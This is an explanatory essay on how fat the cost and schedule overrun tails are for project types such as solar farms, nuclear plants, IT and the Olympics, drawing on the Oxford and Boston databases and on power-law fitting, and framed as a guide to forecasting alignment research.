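# Which project types have thin or fat overrun tails, and where alignment research falls

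## What an overrun is and what makes its tail thin or fat

Large projects tend to cost more and take longer than their planners expect, and some kinds of project overrun far more than others. Suppose a company approves a solar farm and a nuclear plant, each with a budget of $1 billion. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares estimated and actual costs for 11,011 projects and finds that solar farms cost on average 1.01 times their estimate and nuclear plants 2.20 times. As a first guess, then, the company can expect to pay $1.01 billion for the solar farm and $2.2 billion for the nuclear plant.

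For the solar farm that is a decent plan, since only one of the 41 solar farms in the data cost more than one and a half times its estimate. More than half of the nuclear plants did, so $2.2 billion is a much less useful number for the nuclear plant. An average of 2.2 could come from a hundred plants that each cost 2.2 times their budget, in which case $2.2 billion would cover the bill. It could also come from ninety plants at 1.33 times their budget and ten plants at ten times, in which case the company has a one in ten chance of a $10 billion bill.

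Software projects come close to that second world. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27 percent. But one project in six had an average cost overrun of 200 percent and a schedule overrun of almost 70 percent. Those projects add 33 percentage points to the overall average cost overrun, so the other five sixths must have come in roughly 8 percent under budget on average. A manager who added 27 percent to every budget would have set aside too much for most projects and far too little for the rest.

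Anyone planning alignment research, the work meant to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend, faces the same problem. Companies that build these systems, and governments that regulate them, have to guess how long the work will take and how much to spend on it. If overruns in alignment research resemble those of solar farms, a team that plans for two years and adds a few months of slack will usually be fine. If they resemble those of nuclear plants, a project that exceeds its slack may exceed it several times over, while other people go on building and selling the systems the research was supposed to make safe. Because the field is young, forecasters have to base their prior, the odds they start from before looking at the particular case, on older kinds of project.

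### Measuring an overrun

A project's cost overrun is its actual cost divided by its estimated cost, with both adjusted for inflation. A ratio of 1.0 means the project was on budget, and 1.5 means it went 50 percent over. An "overrun of 200 percent" is therefore a ratio of 3. Schedule overrun is actual duration divided by planned duration.

The baseline is the estimate in the denominator, and the size of an overrun depends heavily on which estimate a researcher picks. A big project collects many estimates over its life, from a feasibility study to a business case to a signed contract, and they usually go up. In *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues (2012) found that 78 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels overran by 16.5 percent on average, measured from the formal decision to build. For 37 of them, the team could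 separate the period before construction from construction itself. Estimates rose by 19.7 percent between the decision and the start of construction, and the final cost then came in 4.5 percent below the estimate at the start of construction. Before the formal decision, estimates had already risen by 63.4 percent on average from the first figure given.

Chained together, those averages suggest that Dutch infrastructure ran about 90 percent over its first estimate, 16.5 percent over the estimate at the decision to build, and slightly under the estimate at the start of construction. This combination is rough because the averages may not cover the same projects. In two cases, researchers could also identify an informal decision, the point at which politicians had in effect committed themselves. The overrun measured from that point was four to five times larger than the overrun measured from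 the formal decision.

The usual baseline for measuring an overrun is the estimate in force at the final decision to build, which companies call the final investment decision. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, two critics of Flyvbjerg's work, objected in 2018 that this baseline inflates overruns, and preferred the budget at the award of the contract. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract suits judging a contractor, while the estimate at the decision to build suits judging whether decision makers knew what they were getting into. For forecasting, the earlier baseline seems right, because a contract baseline leaves out whatever went wrong before the award. In the 37 Dutch projects, the average cost increase came entirely before construction began.

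Inflation can do as much damage as a shifting baseline. Cantarelli and colleagues name the mixing of nominal and real prices as the main reason why studies report such different average overruns. Hinkley Point C, a two-reactor nuclear plant that the French electricity company EDF is building in Somerset, England, makes a good worked case:

- **At approval.** In EDF's *Final contracts signed for Hinkley Point C*, its announcement of September 2016, the company gave a construction cost of £18 billion and promised the first electricity in 2025. A later review, EDF's *Clarifications on Hinkley Point C project*, added £1.5 billion to reach £19.6 billion in 2015 money, which implies a baseline of about £18.1 billion in 2015 money.
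- **Now.** In EDF's *2025 annual results* (2026), the company expects £35 billion, again in 2015 money, and the first reactor in 2030.

In real terms, the forecast overrun is £35 billion divided by £18.1 billion, or about 1.9. £35 billion in 2015 prices is almost £49 billion in today's, according to a Financial Times figure in Digital Look's *EDF reports lower earnings after fresh Hinkley Point impairment*. Dividing that by the original £18 billion gives 2.7, but this counts a decade of ordinary inflation as part of the overrun.

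Even here the baseline is somewhat unclear. EDF called its £18 billion figure "nominal", which it defined as including each year's inflation. Taken literally, this means the real baseline was lower than £18 billion and the real overrun somewhat higher than 1.9. The plant is also unfinished, and EDF estimates that another year's delay would cost £1 billion. The schedule overrun so far is about 1.55, with first power now expected about fourteen years after signature instead of the planned nine or so.

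The simplest measure of extreme risk is the tail share, the percentage of projects of one type that exceed their baseline by more than 50 percent. In the 2026 data, it is about 2 percent for solar farms and 55 percent for nuclear plants. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured both from the final investment decision, without inflation, and they note that using an earlier baseline or including inflation would make such figures significantly higher. However, the tail share does not distinguish a project at 1.6 times its budget from one at 16 times.

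### How fast the chances fall

Next, a planner wants to know how quickly the odds drop as overruns get worse. Human height is the standard example of a quick drop. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, point out that even the tallest and shortest adults are within about a factor of two of the mean, so the mean describes nearly everybody fairly well. The odds drop more slowly for town sizes. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 people in the 2000 census, but that average is of little use because a large part of the population lives in cities thousands of times bigger than a hamlet.

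Height roughly follows the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Its tails are thin, meaning that extreme values become rare so fast that the average is a usable guide. In a fat tail, extreme values are common enough to dominate the average or make it unstable.

The lognormal distribution falls between the thin-tailed and fat-tailed cases. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. Costs plausibly behave this way, since a design change can add 10 percent to labor and a delay can then add 20 percent to everything, including that labor. A lognormal quantity cannot go below zero, and its distribution stretches out to the right. If the spread is wide enough, a lognormal can look a lot like a fat-tailed distribution over the range covered by the data.

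The fattest tails in common use follow a power law:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^−α, for x at or above m

Here X is the overrun ratio, m is the point where the tail begins, and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a fatter tail.

The formula has a peculiar property, and it is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a project has already passed 1.5 times its budget. The chance that it goes on to pass 3 times is

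P(X > 3) / P(X > 1.5) = (3/m)^−α / (1.5/m)^−α = 2^−α

The m and the starting point both cancel, so the chance of a further doubling depends only on α. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted α = 2.63 to four project types built from repeated units (solar, wind, transmission lines and pipelines) and α = 0.97 to all their other types pooled together. The chance of doubling is about 16 percent with 2.63 and about 51 percent with 0.97, and it is the same from 3 to 6 as from 6 to 12. A pipeline that has run badly over is probably near its final cost, whereas a project from the other group that has just doubled its cost has about an even chance of doubling it again.

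The table compares these with a normal and a lognormal distribution, both set so that the median project lands on budget and one project in five exceeds 1.5 times its budget.

| Distribution of overruns | Chance of passing 3 times budget, once past 1.5 | Chance of passing 6 times budget, once past 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.2% | effectively zero |
| Lognormal | 6% | 0.05% |
| Power law, α = 2.63 | 16% | 2.6% |
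| Power law, α = 0.97 | 51% | 26% |

So a planner who assumes a bell curve when the bottom row is correct will underestimate the chance of a tripled budget by a factor of more than 200. This arithmetic holds only if the power law already applies at 1.5 times the budget. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, found that the best fit for IT projects started at 2.0, so for those projects it is safer to run the example from 2 to 4 times the budget.

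### When the average stops working

The mean cost is finite only if α is above 1, and the variance, which measures the spread around the mean, is finite only if α is above 2. We can see this by dividing the tail into bands, each twice as expensive as the one before: 1.5 to 3 times the budget, 3 to 6, 6 to 12 and so on. Each band has 2^−α times as many projects as the previous one, at twice the cost, so it adds 2^(1−α) times as much to the mean. If α is above 1, these contributions shrink and their sum is finite. If α is 1 or less, each band adds at least as much as the one before, so the sum is infinite. The variance uses squared costs, which quadruple from band to band, so its contributions shrink only if α is above 2.

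When the mean exists, the average overrun of projects beyond m is mα/(α − 1). If α is 2.63, projects that have passed 1.5 times their budget end up at 2.4 times on average, which is bad but something a finance department can plan for. If α is 1.3, the average rises to 6.5 times. If α is 0.97, the mean does not exist.

An infinite mean is a property of the fitted curve. Real projects have finite costs because sponsors eventually run out of money or patience, and any finite list of past projects has a finite average, which is 1.54 for the α = 0.97 group. In practice, an infinite mean is a sign that the average of past projects will not settle as more are added, because eventually one will be big enough to move it. When α is between 1 and 2, the average does settle in theory, but often too slowly to be useful.

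Among 4,677 IT projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found a median overrun of 1.0 and a mean of 1.8. The largest overrun was on a workflow software customization budgeted at $1,500 that ended up costing $425,000, about 280 times the estimate. That one job raises the mean of the entire sample by 0.06. The overrun ratio ignores project size, so even a small job can have a large effect on the mean. A mean well above the median is a common first sign of a fat upper tail, but only a hint, because any right-skewed distribution will show it, even a mild lognormal.

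### Two conventions for α

Papers use α for two different exponents, so their values can't always be compared directly. The α above describes the chance of *exceeding* x. Many authors instead report the exponent of the density, the curve whose area over an interval gives the probability of landing in it. The chance of exceeding x is the area under that curve to the right of x, and integrating x^−a gives something proportional to x^−(a−1), so the density exponent is larger by exactly one. Clauset and colleagues, whose fitting method much of this research follows, use α for the density exponent, and so does the 2022 IT paper. The 2026 paper uses α for the chance of exceeding x, even though Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier co-wrote both papers.

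The IT paper's headline exponent of 2.3 must be reduced by one, to 1.3, before it can be compared with the 2.63 for solar farms and pipelines. At 1.3, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and a project past the start of the tail has about a 41 percent chance of doubling its cost again. Without the conversion, software would wrongly appear to have a finite variance and look nearly as safe as a solar farm.

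## What databases of finished projects show

Much of the evidence on how overruns differ by project type comes from a database that Bent Flyvbjerg, an emeritus professor at Oxford, started in the 1990s with roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. He and his team took five years to gather the first 258 projects, according to *How Big Things Get Done*, his 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, quoted in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. The database now has more than 16,000 projects. In their 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the 11,011 projects whose costs they could compare on the same terms, grouped into 23 types.

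Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) explain in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* that collecting the data is slow because no statistical agency does it. The team got some figures from project owners' accounts and the rest from auditors' reports, official reports and academic research. For the 2026 paper, it rejected interviews, questionnaires, newspaper articles and conference papers without peer review. Overruns are in real terms, measured from the final investment decision. A project type needed at least ten projects to get its own row. The projects come from 126 countries, and most were finished in this century. Together they are worth almost $5 trillion in 2025 prices.

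The table gives twelve of the 23 types. The last column converts each tail share back into a number of projects.

| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun (ratio) | Tail share | Projects in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2.4% | 1 |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 1.08 | 4.0% | 2 |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7.1% | 6 |
| Pipelines | 437 | 1.14 | 9.6% | 42 |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10.0% | 208 |
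| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27.2% | 101 |
| Aerospace | 97 | 1.60 | 42.3% | 41 |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18.3% | 979 |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37.3% | 112 |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 54.6% | 107 |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76.2% | 16 |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52.0% | 13 |

The other eleven types, including mines, bridges, tunnels, weapons and ordinary buildings, have means of 1.18 to 1.71 and tail shares of 13 to 33 percent.

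These averages change somewhat between versions of the database. In 2021, Flyvbjerg and Bester used data on 2,062 public projects and reported average cost overruns of 24 percent for roads, 40 percent for rail and 85 percent for dams. The 2026 figures are 15, 39 and 75 percent. The order of the project types therefore seems more reliable than the exact averages.

Almost half of the projects in the database are IT projects, and these may be rather old. A 2022 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues covered 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, at a total cost of $56.5 billion. The 2026 paper includes 5,360, so the two samples are probably much the same. The average project in the 2022 sample cost about $10 million, far less than a nuclear plant.

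### Averages and tails rank the types differently

IT has the fifth-highest mean overrun of the 23 project types, but fourteen types have a larger tail share, including railways, tunnels and office buildings. Aerospace has more than twice IT's tail share but a lower mean overrun.

The reason is that IT projects in the tail go much further over budget. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book, as quoted in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, puts their average overrun at 447 percent, which means they cost about five and a half times their estimate. With the 2026 figures, the tail contributes 0.183 × 5.47, or about 1.0, to the mean of 1.73. The other 82 percent of projects contribute 0.73, so on average they must have cost about 0.9 times their estimate.

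In the extracts that Friedemann prints, nuclear plants in the tail overran by 204 percent on average and Olympic Games by 200 percent. By the same arithmetic, the plants and Games outside the tail finished at about 1.2 times their budgets on average. An Olympic host can therefore expect a large overrun and plan for it. An IT project, by contrast, will probably finish near budget, but has slightly less than a one in five chance of costing several times that much. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) finds that IT has the fattest tail of any project type, measured by how slowly the odds of an overrun fall as its size increases.

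With a tail like that, it takes many projects to get a stable average. The Oxford group's mean IT overrun was 27 percent with 1,471 projects and 73 percent with 5,360. The 2022 paper also collects smaller studies by other researchers, and their averages vary widely too. One found a mean cost overrun of 10 percent across 89 in-house software projects, another found 25 percent across 155 projects at an Indian vendor, and a third found 67 percent across 72 projects in 23 organizations. The third study included a project that went more than 500 percent over budget. A study of 89 projects can easily miss such a case, and its average will then be too low.

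In one study, bespoke software projects were less likely than standard ones to go far over budget, which doesn't fit the idea that bespoke work is riskier. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects and counted those more than 25 percent over budget as outliers. About a quarter of the projects to install standard software were outliers, compared with 18 percent of the bespoke software projects. Perhaps buyers of a standard package underestimate the work of fitting it to their organization, which can be as bespoke as writing new code. But projects that their own staff described as unique were three times as likely to become outliers, so the label on the product may be a poor guide to how much of the work is new.

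### A second database

Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University published the main comparison set in 2025. It covers 662 energy projects in 83 countries, built between 1936 and 2024. More than 60 percent of them went over budget, and the average project cost 40 percent more than planned and took almost two years longer, according to Hurley in the university's account of the study. The set includes some fairly small projects, since the minimum size was 1 megawatt for a power plant and 10 kilometers for a transmission line, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025).

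Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* gives the averages by technology, which can be set against Oxford's.

| Technology | Mean overrun, Oxford | Mean overrun, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 102.5% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 36.7% |
| Fossil-fuel plants | 18% | 9.7% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | −3.6% |
| Solar power | 1% | −2.2% |

The Boston figures are lower in every row, and for dams they are only half as high. But the order is almost the same, except that solar and transmission swap places at the end with the smallest overruns. Schedule overruns follow a similar pattern. Nuclear plants took 64 percent longer than planned in the Boston data and 65 percent longer in Flyvbjerg's, while solar farms stayed close to their planned dates. These are averages, so they support the ranking of project types but don't show how fat each tail is.

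The 662 projects in the Boston set had a combined budget of $812 billion and cost $1.358 trillion, or 67 percent over. The average project went only 40.6 percent over. The 67 percent figure gives more weight to projects with big budgets, so those projects must have overrun by larger percentages, on average, than projects with small budgets.

The overall average also depends on the mix of projects in the sample. Sovacool's group had published an earlier set of 401 electricity projects in 2014. *An international comparative assessment of construction cost overruns for electricity infrastructure*, by Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, reported a mean overrun of 66.3 percent for that set. If all 401 are also in the 2025 set, with the same figures, the 261 added projects went over budget by only about 1 percent on average. A sample with more solar farms and fewer reactors will have a lower average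 even if neither type has changed, so the lower average doesn't show that the world got much better at building power plants.

### Do bigger projects overrun more?

Sovacool and Ryu looked for sizes at which overruns start to grow faster. Power Magazine reports two such breakpoints, at 1,280 and 1,561 megawatts. Costs grew disproportionately more in projects above the higher breakpoint, which is about the output of one very large reactor. Ryu told Hurley that this may call for a different approach to planning large energy infrastructure.

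The group's earlier work suggests more caution. In their 2014 paper *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns*, Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent tested six hypotheses on the 401 projects and concluded that many ideas from the literature appeared to be wrong. Grist reported that bigger projects had bigger overruns only among hydroelectric dams, that nuclear plants overran whatever their size, and that larger fossil-fuel plants, wind farms, solar farms and transmission lines had fewer overruns than smaller ones.

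The two results can both be right, because size and technology are correlated. In the 2014 data, the average dam had a capacity of 1,865 megawatts and the average nuclear plant 987, while the average wind or solar farm had less than 40. Projects above 1,561 megawatts are therefore mostly dams, nuclear plants and a few large fossil-fuel plants. Unless a regression controls properly for technology, some of the effect of being a dam or a reactor will appear as an effect of size. The threshold would then be a poor guide to overruns on a 2,000-megawatt solar farm.

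A separate study of wind farms supports this reading. Sovacool, Enevoldsen and colleagues, in *Cost performance and risk in the construction of offshore and onshore wind farms*, found no significant relationship between size and overrun among 51 farms commissioned between 2000 and 2015. Location mattered more, with onshore farms going over budget by 1.7 percent on average and offshore farms by 9.6 percent. The study also found some sign of higher risk for large farms far from shore that used new turbines and foundations, so even a project type with a good record can include a riskier subtype.

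The mix of project types also affects comparisons between rich and poor countries. In the 2025 data, cost escalation was, surprisingly, 37 percent higher in high-income economies than in low-income ones, and cost growth was 74 percent higher in North America than in sub-Saharan Africa. Power Magazine suggests that layers of oversight and changing rules may be to blame. North America was also the worst region in the 2014 data, but Grist attributes that mainly to its many nuclear plants. Without them, it did about as well as other regions or better.

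The two studies mostly agree about learning. The 2014 study found that transmission projects had clearly improved over time, wind and solar had improved slightly, and nuclear plants had become slightly worse. The 2025 study found that learning reduced overruns for solar and wind after 1976 but not for nuclear plants.

### Long projects and late projects

The evidence suggests that costs are higher both for projects planned to be long and for projects that run late, but neither effect is large enough to explain the gap between the safest and riskiest project types.

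The best figure for the effect of project length comes from the public-sector IT projects, where Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that each additional year added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost overrun. At that rate, a five-year project would overrun by about 17 points more than a one-year project. In the Oxford database, average duration ranges from one year for the quickest project type to 14 years for the slowest. If the IT figure applied across that whole range, which is a large extrapolation, duration would account for about 55 points, less than half the 119-point gap between the average solar farm and the average nuclear plant.

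Some of the 4.2 points may also reflect delays caused by trouble, rather than trouble caused by length. If the researchers counted the years that projects actually took, these delays would make duration look more harmful than it is. A manager who cuts a five-year project into five one-year projects therefore might not save the full 17 points.

The most detailed numbers on lateness are for nuclear projects. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2018) bases its forecast for a planned Swiss repository on the record of 216 nuclear plants and waste stores, 200 of them with schedule data. The table gives the overrun that each listed share of these projects exceeded.

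| Share of nuclear projects that did worse | Cost overrun | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 40% |
| 20% | 202% | 104% |
| 10% | 281% | 145% |
| 5% | 427% | 163% |

Schedule overruns have a noticeably thinner tail than cost overruns, apart from extremes such as the worst delay, which was 2,200 percent. The gap is similar in public IT projects, where the typical outlier cost 130 percent more than planned but took only 41 percent longer. A team in trouble can apparently increase its costs much faster than it extends its schedule, for example by hiring more people or replacing a contractor.

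Among the nuclear projects, each additional 10 percent of delay was associated with an additional 11 percent of cost overrun. Budzier and colleagues call the correlation strong, but it is 0.39, so delay accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in cost overrun. Many projects finished very late without a matching cost overrun, or went far over budget without a matching delay.

Sovacool and Ryu found that the link between delay and cost changes once a project is 87.5 percent late, as owners re-scope or restructure it. A plant planned to take six years to build reaches that point after eleven and a quarter years. About three in ten of the nuclear projects in the Swiss forecast were at least that late.

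The link between delay and cost varies by project type. In the 2014 tests, delay was clearly linked to higher costs for transmission lines, dams and nuclear plants, but the link was much weaker for wind farms and fossil-fuel plants. Solar farms that ran late became cheaper, according to Grist, most likely because panel prices were falling so quickly. Delay can save money when the price of a project's main input is falling and the input hasn't been bought yet.

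### How much the small samples can support

In the top rows of the Oxford table, the tails contain one solar farm, two transmission projects and six wind farms. If we treat each sample as random, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true tail share runs from about 0.1 to 13 percent for solar, 0.5 to 14 percent for transmission and 3 to 15 percent for wind.

All three intervals include 10 percent, the tail share of ordinary roads, so these data can't show that any one of the three has a thinner tail than roads. Pipelines have a much larger sample, and their tail share is almost the same as roads'.

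The contrast between solar and the bottom of the table is much more reliable. The same calculation gives 47 to 62 percent for nuclear plants and 53 to 92 percent for the Olympics, both far from the solar range, so only a very unusual sample would reverse the order.

Means are more sensitive to extreme projects than tail shares are, especially in small samples. If the team found one more solar farm that had cost ten times its budget, the tail share would go from 2.4 to 4.8 percent, but the mean would jump from 1.01 to 1.22, and solar would fall from first place to below roads, fossil-fuel plants and water projects. Nuclear waste storage ranks last, with a mean of 3.33 across 25 projects. In 2018 the group had 22 of them, with median overruns of 40 percent for high-level waste and 73 percent for less radioactive waste. A mean so far above the medians suggests that a few very large overruns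 account for most of it.

The data also underrepresent China, which has expanded solar and wind power faster than any other country but accounts for only 141 of the 11,011 projects. The thin tails for solar and wind come mainly from projects in other countries. There is no particular reason to think that Chinese projects do worse, but the data can't show whether they do.

### The projects that are missing

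A database of finished projects leaves out cancelled ones. Budzier and Flyvbjerg open their paper with such a case. In May 1996, Britain's Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters awarded a £1 billion contract to change how 17 million people collected their benefits at 20,000 post offices. They abandoned the project three years later with the software unfinished, and the public received nothing for the money. It was last forecast to finish three years late and 30 percent over budget. Even if a researcher recorded that 30 percent as the final cost overrun, the project would fall well outside the tail.

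The data on nuclear power have similar gaps. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, began five reactors in the 1970s and finished one. The list of plants behind the Swiss forecast includes only the finished reactor, WPPSS 2. The same study obtained usable cost data for 22 of the 87 waste facilities it looked into. Nearly all of those 22 were complete, and the rest were at least three quarters complete.

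Leaving out cancelled projects probably makes tails look thinner than they are, because sponsors are more likely to give up on a project whose costs are rising sharply. The size of the effect depends on how many were cancelled. If 18 of 100 finished IT projects are in the tail, and we add 10 abandoned projects and count them all as tail cases, the tail share rises from 18 percent to about 25 percent. Counting them all probably overstates the tail, since some sponsors sensibly stop a bad project early, say after six months, and avoid an overrun at little cost.

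*How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* points out that a project with a large overrun is almost never quite the one its planners first costed, because the design has changed along the way. Other projects are cut back. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that over the last four years of their data, half of public IT projects had suffered budget cuts averaging 75 percent. Some of the projects that seem to have come in under budget may simply have delivered less.

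Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that record-keeping creates a selection problem too. They could only use projects with good written records, and an organization that keeps and shares such records is probably better run than most, so real overruns would be worse than the table shows. There may also be a bias in the other direction, since auditors often write reports about projects *because* they have gone wrong. The team reports that its findings held across different types of source, which makes it unlikely that auditors' choices created the whole pattern.

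Flyvbjerg and Bester describe a subtler kind of selection. Suppose ten honest planners estimate the cost of ten similar bridges, and the government builds the three that look cheapest. The planners of those three are more likely to have guessed too low, so the bridges will tend to overrun. This is a serious problem for studies of planners' honesty, but it matters less for forecasting, because a newly approved project has gone through the same filter.

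### Overlap between the databases

The agreement between Oxford and Boston is weaker evidence if the two contain the same projects. Oxford's database draws partly on academic research, and the world has built only several hundred nuclear reactors, so any two large samples of them will share many. Oxford's own sample of nuclear plants grew only from 194 in 2018 to 196 in 2026.

The two sources may overlap even more on the thin-tailed types. The 2014 study of 401 electricity projects included 50 transmission projects, which went over budget by 8 percent on average, and 39 solar facilities, which went over by about 1 percent. Oxford's table has 50 transmission projects at 8 percent and 41 solar farms at 1 percent. Oxford probably took many of these cases from the 2014 study, though the match could be a coincidence. If so, the two sources together provide little more evidence about solar and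 transmission than one alone. The projects that Sovacool and Ryu added later are a better check, and with them included, both types come in slightly under budget.

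## Statistical tests of how fat the tails are

Researchers estimate how fast the odds fall as overruns get larger by fitting a curve to the worst overruns, then check whether a different curve would fit just as well. The most detailed example is the 2022 study of IT projects by Flyvbjerg and colleagues.

The team asked 367 firms for their project records, and 29 agreed. Some of the 29 were software vendors and consultancies with many clients, so the records covered 2,739 projects at 872 firms. The team got records of another 2,653 projects through freedom of information requests to US federal agencies. It had both an estimated and an actual cost for 4,677 of all these projects. Most were small, with a median budget of about $0.7 million.

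### Fitting the tail of IT projects

A power law rarely describes a whole set of projects, only those beyond some threshold m. For a given m, the best estimate of the exponent is the value that makes the observed overruns most probable:

α = n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

Here n is the number of projects beyond m, and the x's are their overrun ratios. If m is 2 and three projects finish at 3, 4 and 8 times their budgets, the logarithms of x/m are 0.41, 0.69 and 1.39, so α is 3 divided by 2.49, or about 1.2. Because the formula uses logarithms, one extreme overrun changes α much less than it changes the mean.

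The study reports density exponents, which are one higher than α. With m at 1.0, which includes every project that went over budget, the density exponent was 3.2, so α was 2.2. The team then tried every other possible m and chose the one with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the share of projects that the fitted curve puts beyond a point and the share actually there. The best threshold was m = 2.0, with a density exponent of 2.3 and an α of 1.3. There were 495 projects beyond that threshold, about 11 percent of the sample.

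The team tested the uncertainty of these estimates by drawing 5,000 random samples from its data and repeating the fit on each. The average α was 1.35, with a standard deviation of 0.20, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 0.95 to 1.75. The range just includes values of 1 or less, at which the mean is infinite. The threshold was much less certain, averaging 2.05 with a standard deviation of 1.22.

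The team then ran a goodness-of-fit test, which compares the real data with artificial samples drawn from the fitted power law. The p-value is the share of artificial samples that fit the curve at least as badly as the real data do, so a high p-value favors the power law. The team got 0.18 with one measure of distance and 0.27 with another. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, who developed the method, reject a power law at 0.1 or below, so the power law passes, though not by a wide margin.

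The fit also roughly predicts the largest overrun. The largest overrun in a sample should grow roughly as the number of projects to the power 1/α, which is 0.77 here, so a sample ten times as large should have a largest overrun about six times as large. For 495 projects beyond a threshold of 2.0, this rule gives a largest overrun of about 240 times the budget, compared with an actual figure of 280.

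### Power law or lognormal

Passing a goodness-of-fit test only means a power law could have produced the data. A lognormal, which always has a finite mean and variance, might have produced them too. The team compared the two using Vuong's test, which measures how probable the observed overruns are under each distribution and whether the difference is larger than expected by chance. The power law fit clearly better, with a p-value below 0.001.

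I would not lean on this result, for two reasons.

The team compared the power law with the lognormal from a threshold of 1.0, although its own best threshold was 2.0. The best power law from 1.0 has an α of 2.2 and predicts only about 12 projects above ten times their budget. The headline power law, with an α of 1.3, predicts about 60, and the study's own plot shows that the real number is even higher. The power law that beat the lognormal therefore differs from the headline one and greatly underestimates the number of extreme overruns.

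The other problem is that lognormals cut off at a threshold include the power law as a limiting case, approached as the log-mean falls far below zero and the spread grows. The best-fitting lognormal therefore can't fit much worse than a power law, and a very lopsided result against the lognormal suggests that the test did not use the best-fitting one. When the team fitted lognormals to resampled data beyond about seven times budget, the average log-mean was −11.95 and the average spread was 3.42. A lognormal with those values is almost a power law, with a density exponent of 2.2 at ten times budget and 2.4 at a hundred times.

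The way the fitted exponent α changes with the threshold is better evidence against an ordinary lognormal. A lognormal's tail gets thinner further out, so α should rise as the threshold rises. In the IT data it falls, from 2.2 at a threshold of 1.0 to 1.3 at 2.0, and then to below 1 for thresholds between 7.1 and 18.8. This is also evidence against a pure power law, which has the same α at every threshold. A mixture of ordinary projects and a few with extreme overruns could produce the fall. The team looked for such a mixture by splitting the projects by size, type, duration and source, and found no significant differences between the tails.

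Only about a hundred projects lie beyond 7.1 times budget, so α has a margin of error of about ±0.2, and the evidence for an infinite mean is weak. The study's discussion section still uses this range to conclude that IT projects have no finite average overrun, although the main fit gives a finite one.

The team also fitted schedule overruns for 962 projects and got an α of 2.3 above a threshold of 1.08. At that α, a project that has run late would have about a 20 percent chance of doubling its duration ratio, compared with 41 percent for cost at an α of 1.3. Part of this gap comes from the thresholds, since the α for cost was also about 2.2 when measured from 1.0. A single exponent seems to fit schedule overruns all the way up from the threshold, while the cost tail gets fatter as overruns grow.

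### What 19 Olympic Games can support

In *Regression to the Tail*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn (2020) ran similar tests on the Olympics. They found usable estimates and final costs for 19 of the 30 Summer and Winter Games from 1960 to 2016. Overruns are measured against the host's bid, and the costs cover only the Games themselves, not general infrastructure such as roads and airports. All 19 Games went over budget, by 172 percent on average.

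Several curves fit the data, but they imply very different true means. A lognormal gives a true mean of 2.69 times the bid, close to the sample mean of 2.72. A simple power law starting at 1.015 has an α of 1.20, and the paper puts its true mean at 8.46. A more flexible power law has an α of about 1.6 and a mean of 3.59. The team also searched for the best threshold and got 1.495, with an α of 1.71. Vuong's test could not distinguish the power law from the lognormal at either threshold, with p-values of 0.085 and 0.80.

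Nineteen cases are too few to estimate α precisely. The standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of n, so the 95 percent interval around 1.20 runs from about 0.7 to 1.7. The interval around 1.71, with about 16 Games left in the tail, runs from 0.9 to 2.5. Together, these intervals allow anything from an infinite mean to a finite variance. According to the paper's abstract, Olympic costs have an infinite mean, but the analysis in the body of the paper gives a finite one.

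The paper advises host cities to ask whether they can accept a 20 percent risk of costs tripling. That figure may be too low, since its published parameters imply about 27 percent for the simple power law and 32 percent for the lognormal. A city can use an estimate of 20 to 30 percent without knowing α. The paper also estimates the *average* overrun, but the range of 170 to 750 percent is much harder to budget for.

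### A finite mean in 2022 and an infinite one in 2025

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, by Flyvbjerg's group, compares all 23 project types and finds that only IT has an α of 1 or less. Percival's newsletter summary of the paper gives IT's α as 0.92, which implies an infinite mean. The 2022 study's main fit has an α of 1.3, which implies a finite mean, even though the two studies probably use mostly the same IT projects.

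New data probably don't explain the change, because the mean overrun is slightly lower in the later sample, at 1.73 instead of 1.8. The two conventions for α don't explain it either. The 2025 paper puts the boundary for an infinite mean at 1, which is correct when α describes the chance of exceeding x, and the 1.3 already uses that convention.

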